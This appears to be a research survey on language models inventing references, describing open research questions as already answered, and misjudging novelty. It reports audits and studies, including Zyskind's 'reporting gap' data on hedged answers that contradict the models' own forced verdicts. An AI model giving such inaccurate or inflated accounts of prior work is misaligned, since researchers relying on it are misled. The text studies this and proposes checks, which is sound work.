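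Some real references always fail such a search, so Zhao and colleagues measured the failure rate before chat assistants came into use and attributed only the later excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law papers. If the trend held until December, these archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method can't identify individual invented references or prove what caused them, but the excess was larger in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing.

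Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, and editors and moderators rarely stopped them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the invented references in arXiv submissions got past the moderators. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85% of the invented references were still there.

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a separate audit of biomedical papers. According to Badalova and Mayr's *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz's team followed the identifiers attached to 97.1 million references and called a reference fabricated if its identifier belonged to a different work and no major database contained its title. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*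 (2026) reported that one paper in 2,828 had such a reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The steep rise agrees with Zhao and colleagues, but the level is much lower. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 in late 2025, less than 4% of that. Practical Neurology notes that the *Lancet* audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, which probably explains much of the gap, since a reference to a paper that doesn't exist will often have none. The audit also estimated how many of its reported cases were correct, but not how many it missed. One in 277 is therefore best read as a minimum.

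Audits of computer science conferences relied more on checking by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the language-processing conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Software flagged 4,104 references whose titles had no close match. Sakai and colleagues then checked the flagged papers by hand, and counted a reference as invented if they found no such work, or only a similar one that differed in at least two main details. They found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%).

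Xu and colleagues did much the same for eight AI and security venues and found invalid references in 1.61% of papers from 2025. Sixteen people spent about a month checking the 2,530 references their software had flagged.

### One in a hundred or one in twenty

Two estimates for NeurIPS 2025 differ widely. Shmatko and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers and listed invented references in 53 of them, or 1.1%. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used a free program called RefChecker and found that roughly one paper in twenty had at least two likely invented references. The gap is wider than these figures suggest, because Shmatko and colleagues counted papers with only one invented reference as well. About half of their 53 papers, or 0.6% of those scanned, had two or more.

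The definitions don't explain this difference. Both teams count works that do not exist and real works with badly altered author lists, and both ignore minor errors.

Shmatko and colleagues work for GPTZero, a company that sells a reference checker. They write that the scan found "hundreds" of invented references, but they list exactly 100, each of which a GPTZero employee confirmed by hand. Since the list contains only confirmed examples, 1.1% is a minimum.

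The figure from Russinovich and colleagues depends on how a program classifies references. Russinovich explains in *RefChecker*, the program's documentation, that the program looks up each reference in five databases. It marks a reference as suspicious if the search fails, if fewer than 60% of the authors match, or if a link or identifier leads to a different paper. A language model then searches the web for a page about the work itself. If it finds none, or only a similar paper by other people, the program can label the reference as probably invented.

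A small error rate in these verdicts could have a large effect. If the program wrongly judges 0.7% of real references to be fake, about 5% of papers with 50 flawless references would receive two or more false verdicts. False verdicts can't easily explain everything, however, because Russinovich and colleagues also found that the rates at several conferences rose after ChatGPT's release. The true share at NeurIPS 2025 is probably somewhere between the two estimates.

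GPTZero profits if people think the problem is large, and Goldman reports that ICLR hired the company to check submissions. But its figure here is the lower of the two, and anyone can look up the references it lists.

### Checkers and penalties

Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers on 104 references, 33 of which they knew to be faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 faulty ones. The test counted wrong identifiers and other ordinary errors as faults, so it doesn't measure the reliability of RefChecker's narrower verdict that a reference is "likely" invented. The sample output in RefChecker's documentation lists 55 errors in the references of *Attention Is All You Need*, which came out five years before ChatGPT.

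Most flags have ordinary explanations. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined 939 references that a checker had failed to match. The software had probably misread the text in 78.5% of cases, and only 5.1% looked like references to works that don't exist. Several flags in the same paper are stronger evidence of an invented reference. Sakai and colleagues confirmed one in 5% of papers with a single flag and 77% of those with four or more.

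Conferences have begun to punish authors for invented references. ICLR 2026 ran an automatic checker and rejected papers whose references were confirmed to be invented, though according to *HALLMARK* (2026) it also reported a significant rate of false positives. ACL 2026 rejected over 100 papers that it had already accepted, after experts confirmed that the references did not exist. Tay reports that arXiv may ban authors for a year if a paper clearly shows that they did not check a model's output, and that invented references count as evidence. After the ban, arXiv will take a paper from them only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. None of these rules applies to posts on alignment forums.

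### Checking a supposed refutation

Suppose a model outputs the claim that Soares and Armstrong refuted the compensation scheme for shutdown in a 2015 paper called "The Limits of Utility Indifference", a title made up for this example. The researcher can check the claim in four steps.

1. Search for the exact title, first on the website of the journal, conference or forum and then on the open web. Only a page for the work itself counts. A mention in another paper's reference list is not enough, because authors copy references from each other without looking them up.
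2. Open the document and compare its title, authors and year with what the model gave. They should all match the same work.
3. If the title does not exist, search for the authors' names together with the topic. Here that would lead to *Corrigibility*, which Soares and Armstrong did write with others.
4. Ask the model for the sentence that states the refutation, and search for it in the document. If it is there, read the argument around it to see which version of the idea it covers.

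How much a failed search means depends on where the work supposedly appeared. A conference publishes a full list of its papers, so if a cited title isn't on it, the model has almost certainly got something wrong. Forum authors rename and delete posts, so a missing post is weaker evidence of a mistake.

Even when the reference is invented, the idea may still have the flaw that the model described, because the model may have attached a false source to a sound argument. A researcher can test this by asking the model for the full argument without references and checking each step.

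## Open questions described as already answered

A model can also cite a real paper and exaggerate how much of the researcher's question it answers. Zyskind gives an example from GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The research question was whether a language model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict which personal details they will share in a conversation. The model's answer began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open" and cited a paper on simulating people's privacy decisions. But that paper tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history. When Zyskind asked the same model for a yes or no based on the same evidence, it answered no and put the chance that the question had already been studied at 30%.

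### Ordinary answers and forced judgments

Zyskind's November 2026 study measures how often six systems describe open questions as already answered: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Each system responded to every question twice, in separate conversations. The first prompt, which produced the "ordinary answer", described a researcher about to start a project and asked, "Has the following research question already been studied?" The second, which produced the "forced answer", demanded a YES or NO and a probability that somebody had studied the question.

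Two models, one from each company, then labelled the ordinary answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer counts as "open" if it states that nobody has studied the question and describes earlier work accordingly. It counts as "studied" if it states that somebody has. All other answers are "hedged", including those that call a question open but describe related work as having done most of it. The reporting gap, in percentage points, is

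100 × [P(forced answer is NO) − P(ordinary answer is "open")]

where P is the share of questions.

To get questions that were really open, Zyskind took 40 from top-rated papers at COLM 2026, a conference on language models. The papers became public only after the models were trained, and the systems' searches excluded them. Astra's forced answer was NO for 39 of the 40 questions (98%), but only 3 of its 40 ordinary answers (8%) plainly described the question as open, a gap of 90 percentage points.

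| System | Forced answer is NO | Ordinary answer is "open" | Reporting gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

A small gap is not always a good sign. Opus has the same gap as Luna partly because it wrongly judged 22% of the new questions to have been studied already.

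Some hedging could reflect real uncertainty. A model that estimates a 30% chance that the question has been studied has to answer NO when forced to choose, but has good reason not to sound certain. Uncertainty can't explain all of the hedging, though. In 127 of the 210 cases where the forced answer gave a chance of 10% or less, the ordinary answer still implied that earlier work had answered some or all of the question.

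The systems were much clearer about questions that had been studied. When Zyskind supplied the paper that answered the question, 88% to 100% of their ordinary answers said plainly that it had been studied. The wording of the request also matters. Of the five versions Zyskind tried on Astra and Sonnet, "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest gaps, 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet.

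### How much the cited papers cover

To test whether the answers exaggerate, Zyskind graded each cited paper twice on the 0-to-4 coverage scale, where 4 means the paper answers the question and 3 means it differs in one core part. One grade recorded the coverage the answer claimed. The other came from Astra, which assessed the paper without seeing the answer. A claim of 3 or 4 is a near-match claim, and it is wrong if Astra's grade is 2 or less.

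On the 40 new questions, 34 of the 43 near-match claims were wrong. Zyskind then had the systems check the cited papers separately, usually with the full text, and they rejected 31 of the 34. Astra may grade its own answers unreliably, but excluding them hardly changes the result, as the other systems rejected 25 of their 28 wrong claims.

Overstating what a single paper did explains few of Astra's hedges. Astra failed to say plainly that the question was open in 37 of its 40 answers, but it made only 6 of the 34 wrong claims. In the rest of those 37 answers, it may have listed several partial overlaps that together made the question seem already answered.

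Zyskind also built "ladders" of questions whose distance from published work is known. Each ladder starts with a question that a published paper answers. One variant changes one core part of the question, another changes two, and a third moves it to a distant field. Suppose the published question is "Do worked examples raise students' test scores?" Changing the outcome gives "Do worked examples keep students from dropping out?" Changing the method as well might give "Do cash payments keep students from dropping out?" Zyskind kept a variant only if searches found no paper that answered it.

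Astra, Luna and Sonnet wrongly claimed 138 near matches for the questions with two changes or a distant field, and 109 of these claims were about the paper the ladder started from. When the models checked the claims separately, they rejected 120 of the 138. They also kept 230 of 245 correct claims about the questions with one change, so they weren't simply rejecting everything.

Checking one paper at a time is probably easier than describing many at once. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in three systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Components that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled, while a component that summarised all the results of a query together made mistakes in 62%. Many of these mistakes were missing citations, not false statements, so the comparison with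 Zyskind's checks is rough.

Zyskind relies on models to assess coverage, but a study with human labels found similar exaggeration. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. For an earlier review, Schultz and others had classified 18 of the articles as substantial treatments and 84 as passing mentions. Three AI tools read all the articles and recognised the 18. But Claude Code, running Opus 5, also classed 40% of the passing mentions as substantial, and Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, did so for 79%. Every quotation these two tools gave appeared word for word in the cited article, so a researcher who checked only the quotations would have missed the problem.

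### Whether sources support the claims

Other researchers have studied the simpler question of whether a cited source supports the sentence that cites it. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (August 2025) put 303 questions to nine public systems, including ordinary AI search engines and "deep research" tools that write long reports. They called a relevant statement unsupported if none of the listed sources supported it. Among the deep research tools, the share of unsupported statements ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity. Between 40% and 80% of these tools' citations led to a source that supported the sentence.

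The figure for Perplexity is hard to reconcile with another result in the same audit, which rated 58% of Perplexity's citations as accurate. The audit used a model as the judge, and the model's ratings of support had a correlation of only 0.62 with those of human annotators.

Later audits vary as well. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. For the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the facts attributed to them. Support fell as the models searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, it dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A researcher who has a model search longer for earlier work may therefore get a more complete list of papers with less reliable descriptions.

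Jeong's *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations in answers to unsolved biomedical questions. Only 0.7% were invented references, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim they were cited for. A second model judge put that figure at 10.6%. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that 11% of 98,020 claims in Google's AI summaries were inconsistent with the cited sources.

These percentages are rough. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models as judges of whether a source supports a claim. The best scored 0.75 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and the differences between the judges were within the margin of error. These audits show that models describe sources unreliably, but not that they make open questions sound answered, because an unsupported claim may understate what a paper did as well as overstate it.

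### The effect of the closest paper

To test what triggers the hedging, Zyskind gave each system an open ladder question with four papers, one that the ladder started from and three that shared only the topic. Zyskind then replaced the starting paper with another that shared only the topic and asked again. Across the six systems, hedging fell from 61% of answers to 33%. The share of forced answers that were NO changed much less, from 97% to 91%.

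Astra's hedging fell from 70% to 18%. The drop was 80 percentage points for questions that differed from the published one in one part, but 25 for those that differed in two. Much of Astra's hedging therefore occurred on questions that were close to published work. If a paper has covered all but one part of a question, it is fair to call the question partly studied, though a researcher still needs to know that the remaining part is open.

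The swap had little effect on Anthropic's systems, which remembered most of the papers that Zyskind had removed. Across all six systems, removing a paper reduced hedging by 47 points if the system didn't remember it, but only by 14 points if it did. So leaving a famous paper off the list won't always stop a model from comparing the idea with it.

On the 40 new questions, 43% of answers were hedged after the closest paper was removed, compared with 55% after a random, less related paper was removed. This 12-point difference is modest, since repeating a prompt changed the rate by almost 7 points.

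### More capable models

Zyskind gave 22 models the same papers and 120 questions. Models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of ability, tended to have larger reporting gaps. The rank correlation was +0.81, where +1 would mean the models rank in the same order on both measures. More capable models also tended to judge study status more accurately, with a correlation of +0.65.

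Better judgment alone can widen the gap. Some older models had small or even negative gaps because they wrongly judged that open questions had already been studied. But more capable models also less often said plainly that the new questions were open (a correlation of −0.75), so their ordinary answers really were less clear. They also remembered more of the ladders' source papers, but accounting for this barely changed the link between capability and the gap.

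The pattern is less certain for the 16 current models in the sample, where the correlation was +0.59 (95% confidence interval +0.07 to +0.89). A researcher can't assume that a weaker model will give clearer advice, or that the next model will be worse.

### Rebuilding the answer

Since the forced answers were mostly right, Zyskind used them to build a better reply in three steps.

1. The system gives its forced answer on whether anyone has studied the question.
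2. It checks each cited paper separately and records which parts of the question the paper leaves unanswered.
3. A fixed template puts the forced answer first, followed by what the closest paper leaves open, and lists the other papers as related work.

A template writes the final text from the model's forced answer, so the model cannot blur the verdict. On the new questions, the share of Astra's answers that plainly described the question as open rose from 8% to 95%. This is close to the 98% of forced answers it got right, as expected, since the template copies those answers, including any mistakes. In a version of the test where all systems received the same papers, the rebuilt answers plainly described 95% to 100% of questions as open with OpenAI's systems, but 82% with Fable and 85% with Opus.

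Telling the models to state their judgment first helped much less. The average share of answers that plainly called the question open rose only from 52% to 63%, because the descriptions of earlier work that followed the judgment still made the question sound partly answered.

Researchers can get much of the benefit without a template by asking which published studies have addressed the question and what they found. When Zyskind tried this wording on 30 open questions, the share that Astra plainly described as open rose from 3% to 80%, and Sonnet's share rose from 47% to 90%. On 30 questions that had already been studied, both models still named every paper that answered them. Someone with a new variant of Armstrong's compensation scheme could start with this wording, then give the model *Corrigibility* in a new conversation and ask which parts of the variant the paper leaves untested.

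### Study status and novelty grades

A researcher might instead ask for a novelty grade, a score for how much the idea adds to earlier work. Zyskind used AUC (area under the curve) to compare grades from 1 to 5 with the probabilities from the forced answers. Each studied question is paired with each open one, and AUC is the share of pairs in which the grade or probability ranks the studied question as more likely to be studied, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

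Suppose a model gives two studied questions probabilities of 90% and 60%, and two open ones 60% and 20%. Of the four pairs, three are in the right order and one is tied, so the AUC is 3.5 / 4 = 0.875.

Zyskind tested the six systems on 40 studied questions and an open version of each. On average, the probabilities had an AUC of 0.84 and the novelty grades had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. Astra gave the studied questions a slightly higher average novelty grade (3.4) than the open ones (3.3). A low novelty grade is therefore poor evidence that somebody has already done the work.

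The 0.84 figure depends partly on Astra's memory, because the lists of papers left out the ones that answered the studied questions. When forced to answer, Astra said YES for 92% of the studied questions whose answering paper it could recall, but for only 21% of the others. A yes-or-no judgment is probably less reliable for obscure work that the search has missed.

Forcing a model to give a verdict does not guarantee a good one either. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested the novelty checks in systems that generate research ideas automatically. They used 400 model-written ideas. No earlier paper on a fixed list covered these ideas, but researchers later published at least part of each. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, AI Scientist's check rejected 52% of the ideas, its successor's rejected 39%, and the check by Si and colleagues rejected 96%.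 With an older model and live searches, the check by Si and colleagues had discarded only about 1% of proposals, so its strictness depends heavily on the set-up. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) likewise found that small changes to a prompt can reverse a model's verdict on more than half of pairs of ideas, even though the ideas themselves stay the same.

Liu and colleagues reduced false alarms to 1.5% by splitting each idea into claims and matching every claim with earlier papers before asking for a verdict. When the judge saw only the abstracts of the nearest papers, the rate was 11.8%. When they rejected an idea if earlier work covered any one of its central claims, the rate was 56.8%, because a new idea can contain an old part. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the ideas, and another Claude model decided which ones researchers had later published, so the exact rates may not hold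 for human proposals.

### Would researchers be misled?

Zyskind suggests that hedged answers could discourage researchers from pursuing open questions, but tested this only on models playing researchers. Each model read a question and an ordinary answer, then recommended pursuing the project as new, pursuing it while explaining what it adds to earlier work, or dropping it. The models recommended explaining what the project adds after 23% of the answers that plainly called the question open and 84% of the others. They recommended dropping the project after only 1 of 240 answers.

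This is weak evidence of harm, because a supervisor would often tell a student to explain how a project differs from the closest paper even if nobody doubted that it was new. The rebuilt answers also had mixed effects. The overall share of recommendations to explain the contribution fell from 70% to 39% with Opus and Astra as readers, but only from 52% to 49% with Sonnet and Luna.

People may react differently from models, especially a student who already doubts the idea. *LitPivot* (2026) provides some evidence from 17 researchers, mostly doctoral students, who developed ideas with a tool that compares each idea with existing papers and suggests changes. They adopted half of the tool's assessments as written, edited 46% before using them, and rejected 4%. If an assessment exaggerated an idea's overlap with earlier work, many of them might have changed a good idea for no reason. But the participants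 worked on assigned ideas and had 30 minutes to improve each one, so the study could not show how often researchers drop their own ideas. In an earlier part of the study, one person found three papers with similar contributions and said that the exercise "has made me question the novelty" of the project.

The labels are a smaller concern than the readers. Zyskind's two labelling models agreed on 87% of ordinary answers. Errors in the other answers could hardly create a gap of 90 points, though they might matter for the smaller gaps. But no human checked the labels, and both models might make the same mistakes about what counts as hedging.

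Most of Zyskind's questions also concern machine learning, where papers usually state their method and results in an abstract. An alignment argument in a long forum post may be harder to divide into core parts, and nobody has measured the reporting gap on alignment questions.

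## Scores for how new an idea is

A question can be open and still not be worth much. Soares and colleagues analysed the compensation scheme for an agent with one shutdown button. Suppose a student asks whether their proofs still hold if the agent has two buttons and either one shuts it down. Perhaps nobody has written this up, so the question is open, but it changes so little that few researchers would call it new.

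A novelty grade measures how much an idea adds to earlier work. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) uses five grades in RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 machine-learning ideas that human reviewers had assessed.

| Grade | Meaning | Ideas in RINoBench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earlier work already contains every aspect of the idea | 75 |
| 2 | The idea is a minor variation of earlier work | 299 |
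| 3 | It combines known approaches in a new way, moves them to a new setting or improves them slightly | 436 |
| 4 | It adds something that earlier work lacks | 403 |
| 5 | It is highly innovative and may open up a new line of research | 168 |

The two-button question probably deserves a 2, although it may be just as open as a question that deserves a 5. Neither the grade nor the study status shows how important a question is. Repeating a drug trial in children is a minor variation, but doctors may urgently need the result. Surprise depends on the result as well as the question. If the proofs failed for two buttons, people who know the scheme would be very surprised, and the student's question would have been a good one even though it seemed dull.

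When a model is given the relevant papers, its grades do rise with distance from earlier work. Zyskind had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade the "ladders" of questions at known distances from a published paper. When the models were given the paper that answered the published question, they gave that question an average grade of about 1.0. Variants that changed one core part got 2.2 to 2.5, and variants that changed two got 2.7 to 2.9. But when Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, the same variants averaged 3.3. The student's question might therefore get a 2 if the model's search finds *Corrigibility* and a 3 if it doesn't.

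### Single ideas, pairs and reference labels

A model judge can score one idea at a time or compare two. Scoring suits a researcher who has only one idea, but it requires a fixed standard for what counts as new. Comparison only requires the model to pick the more novel idea, which is useful for ranking a batch, though the winner may still not be new.

The order of the two ideas can also affect the verdict. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht and colleagues therefore ask each judge about a pair six times, three times in each order, and count the votes. If a judge always picks whichever idea comes first, the two ideas tie at three votes each.

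Researchers need reference labels to test whether the scores are accurate. Tian and Liang (2026), in *NoveltyScope*, mention one test that treats the later of two papers as more novel, which is wrong when the later paper is a trivial follow-up. Schopf and Färber instead started from 6,410 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2022 and 2023. Reviewers had scored each paper's "novelty and significance" separately for its technical and empirical sides. Schopf and Färber dropped papers whose scores differed by more than one point, averaged the rest and sorted the averages into the five grades. A language model then condensed each paper into a short idea. Each idea comes with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers.

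These labels mix novelty with importance, as the name of the reviewers' scores shows, so a model that judged novelty perfectly would still disagree with some of them. The reviewers had also read whole papers, including the results, while the models are given only the idea. Schopf and Färber warn that the labels reflect the customs of one machine-learning conference and may undervalue theoretical work, which makes up a good part of alignment research.

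### A pull towards the middle

Schopf and Färber had seven models grade the 277 ideas in RINoBench's test set. They scored the results with macro-F1, which is built from precision and recall. For each grade,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. Suppose that of ten ideas, one deserves "low", eight deserve "medium" and one deserves "high". A model that answers "medium" every time is right about 80% of them. Its F1 is 0.89 for "medium" but 0 for the other two grades, so its macro-F1 is only 0.30, or 30 on the 100-point scale that these studies use. Another model gets the low and the high idea right but calls one medium idea "low" and two "high". It is right about only 70% of the ideas, but its macro-F1 is 65.

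The best of the seven models, GPT-5, scored 17.2. None of the seven correctly gave any idea a 1, and most of their grades were 3s and 4s. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) got similar results with six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro; the scores ranged from 15.1 to 17.1. Zyskind's six newer systems averaged 18.4, and none of them gave a 5.

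These scores are worse than they look, because someone who drew grades at random, using each as often as the reviewers did, would score about 20. Schopf and Färber's seven models were also off by 0.93 to 1.04 grades on average, more than the 0.86 that would come from giving every idea in the test set a 3. Schopf and Färber call the models' error a fairly small deviation from the reviewers.

The models may have given all those 3s because they lacked the papers that would have shown the ideas to be old. Zyskind tested this on 20 conference submissions that reviewers had rated low in novelty, adding to each a close earlier paper that a reviewer had cited and the authors had left out. Only 3 of 40 grades changed, each from 3 to 2, so missing papers explain little. The scale may also contribute, because grade 3 covers small improvements, new settings and new combinations, and most research ideas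 fit at least one of these.

Instructions can push a model towards or away from the middle grade. Tian and Liang compared a single model's grades with those of a four-role system, in which one copy of the model argues for a low grade, another argues for a high one, a third decides and a fourth checks the decision. On 50 papers, ten for each grade, the four-role system reduced the average error from 1.48 to 1.26 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 1.22 to 1.16 with a Qwen3 model. But they instructed the single model to prefer a 3 to an extreme grade when the evidence was mixed, and discouraged the four-role system from defaulting to 3. They acknowledge that this could explain the difference. Giving every paper a 3 would produce an average error of 1.20, and only the four-role Qwen3 system did better.

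### Reading the grade from inside the model

Schopf and colleagues suspect that models can judge novelty better than their grades show. The models' written reasons covered most of the reviewers' arguments, even when the grades were wrong. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models gave many more arguments than the reviewers did. A model that lists every overlap and every difference will cover most of what a reviewer might mention, whatever grade the idea deserves.

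Their method, Think-Probe-Respond, tries to extract the better estimate in three steps.

1. The model reasons about an idea's novelty. Its instructions describe the five grades in words, without numbers.
2. At the end of the reasoning, a program reads the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model computes before choosing its next word. A simple statistical classifier, trained on ideas with known grades, predicts the grade from these numbers.
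3. The program adds the description of the predicted grade to the model's text, and the model writes a justification that fits it.

The method scored between 20.0 and 25.2 on nine open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect. On average, this was about four points better than the best alternative for the same model, a relative gain of 22.3%. Predictions also spread more evenly over the scale, although three models from the Qwen3 family still never correctly predicted a score of 1.

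Part of the gain may come from training, where the classifier learns how often reviewers use each grade. But Schopf and colleagues also trained the language models themselves on graded ideas, and this helped less, so the hidden states seem to contain something useful. The reasoning adds only a little to it. Averaged over the nine models, a classifier scored 20.0 when given the hidden state at the first word of the reasoning and 22.3 when given the one at the last word.

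Only the companies that make models such as Claude and GPT-6 can read their hidden states, but Zyskind got a similar result from written answers alone. He averaged nine estimates from six models and used 215 graded ideas to set the cutoffs between grades. For example, if poor ideas average 2.8 and good ones 3.4, a cutoff of 3.1 separates many of them, even though the models would rate nearly all of them 3. This predictor scored 24.3. It requires a few hundred graded ideas from the same field, and no such collection exists for alignment proposals.

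### Ideas the models remember

RINoBench's papers have been public for years, so a model may have been trained on the paper whose idea it is grading. Zyskind checked this by describing ideas to his six systems, without giving them any papers or search, and asking them to name a work that had already carried out each idea. He counted an idea as recognised if the system named a work that dated from the submission year or later and was not among the idea's references. The systems recognised 72% of the ideas that reviewers had graded 5 and 33% of those graded 1.

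A serious objection to the test is that a model might remember a paper and call its idea old, because by now it is. In ordinary answers, the six systems described 58% of the top-graded ideas as already studied, compared with 28% of the lowest-graded. A trained predictor could also use familiarity as a clue to an idea's grade, since famous papers tend to have high grades. That might have helped Think-Probe-Respond, though Zyskind found that four of its models recognised far fewer ideas, between 3% and 29%.

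The models' grades ranked the ideas about equally well whether or not the models recognised them. Zyskind compared ideas that reviewers had graded 4 or 5 with those graded 1 or 2. The models' grades separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.68 overall, 0.68 for ideas they had not recognised and 0.67 for ideas they had, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The recognition check is rough, because a model may remember a paper without being able to name it, or name the wrong one. Still, if the grades depended mostly on memory, the AUCs for recognised and unrecognised ideas should differ.

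The grades contain some information about novelty, even though the models' macro-F1 scores are at the level of guessing. If a model grades one idea a 3 and another a 4, reviewers are somewhat more likely to prefer the second. Across 18 models, the more capable ones ranked the ideas better.

### How one sentence changes the verdict

Sternlicht and colleagues avoided the memory problem by using papers submitted to ICLR 2026, after all six models they tested as judges had been trained. ICLR reviewers no longer give separate novelty scores, so they used Claude Opus 4.6 to find sentences in the reviews that affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A doctoral student checked 50 of these sentences and agreed with Claude on 47.

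A paper counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, the conference accepted it and its average rating was in the top tenth for its area. Less novel papers met the opposite conditions. This gave 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones. For a second comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 154 ideas, given only the research area and no literature. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each was less novel than the accepted paper it was paired with. To test this assumption, a computer science professor judged 30 pairs without knowing which idea the model had written. The professor picked the human idea in all 30, including 25 where a strong model judge had picked the generated one.

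With the standard prompt and ties counted as half right, the judges picked the correct idea in 80% to 87% of the pairs of human ideas. These pairs should have been easy, because they came from opposite ends of the conference's ratings. When one idea in the pair was machine-generated, accuracy ranged from 57% to 88%.

Sternlicht and colleagues then varied the prompt. Two of the versions differ mainly in whether they mention reviewers.

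| | Prompt that mentions reviewers | Prompt that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Role | You review research in AI and machine learning | The same |
| Background | Reviewers at a leading AI conference considered one of these two ideas novel and the other not | None |
| Task | Pick the idea they considered novel | Pick the idea that is novel |

A researcher might use either version without thinking much about it. For the pairs with a generated idea, these were the results, again with ties counted as half right:

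| Judge | Accuracy with reviewers mentioned | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.5% | 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.2% | 44.5% |

If ties count as wrong, GPT-5.4's accuracy differs by 52.6 points between the two prompts. It gave different verdicts under the two prompts on 55.8% of the pairs. The 55.8% figure does not depend on the labels, because two different verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

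Sternlicht and colleagues tested whether the mention of reviewers led the judges to look for the idea that resembled a real conference paper, and so to recognise human writing instead of novelty. They rewrote all the ideas in the same plain format, and the prompts still had the same effects. The mention may also work as an appeal to prestige. In any case, nobody can honestly use the better prompt to compare two ideas that reviewers haven't seen.

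On pairs of human ideas, with ties counted as wrong, the same change of prompt lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. Someone who had tested both on published papers would have chosen GPT-5.4 as the steadier judge, but its accuracy on generated ideas fell below chance.

The standard prompt also warns judges not to count a haphazard combination of common methods as novel. Removing this warning and two similar ones barely changed accuracy on the pairs of human ideas, but it lowered every judge's accuracy on the pairs with a generated idea by 5 to 13 points. So without the warnings, the judges more often mistook a combination of common methods for a new idea. The student's two-button question is trivial in a different way, but a prompt for grading it should probably include a similar warning about minor variations.

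### More reading and more thinking

Giving the judges related abstracts or more reasoning helped less than choosing the right prompt. When Sternlicht and colleagues added five related abstracts for each idea, accuracy on the pairs with a generated idea rose by 11 points for two of the judges and did not change significantly for the other four. Reducing reasoning from high to low lowered accuracy by at most 7 points, and some judges did better with less reasoning.

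On single ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited web searches reached a macro-F1 of 78. Claude Opus 4.6, given only the five abstracts, scored 11 points higher at a tenth of the cost. Two specialised systems, the Idea Novelty Checker and AI Scientist's novelty check, scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest plain prompt.

Earlier papers can mislead a judge as well as inform it. Sternlicht and colleagues looked at ten cases where the abstracts had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel. After seeing a separate paper on each concept, it called the idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In another, the judge had correctly rated an idea as not novel because it only assembled known components, but changed its verdict because none of the five abstracts described the whole assembly.

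However, the test may undervalue searching. Sternlicht and colleagues excluded everything published after 1 March 2025, more than six months before the submission deadline, to keep the judges from finding the submitted papers. The judges therefore could not find newer papers that might have made an idea look old to reviewers who knew of them.

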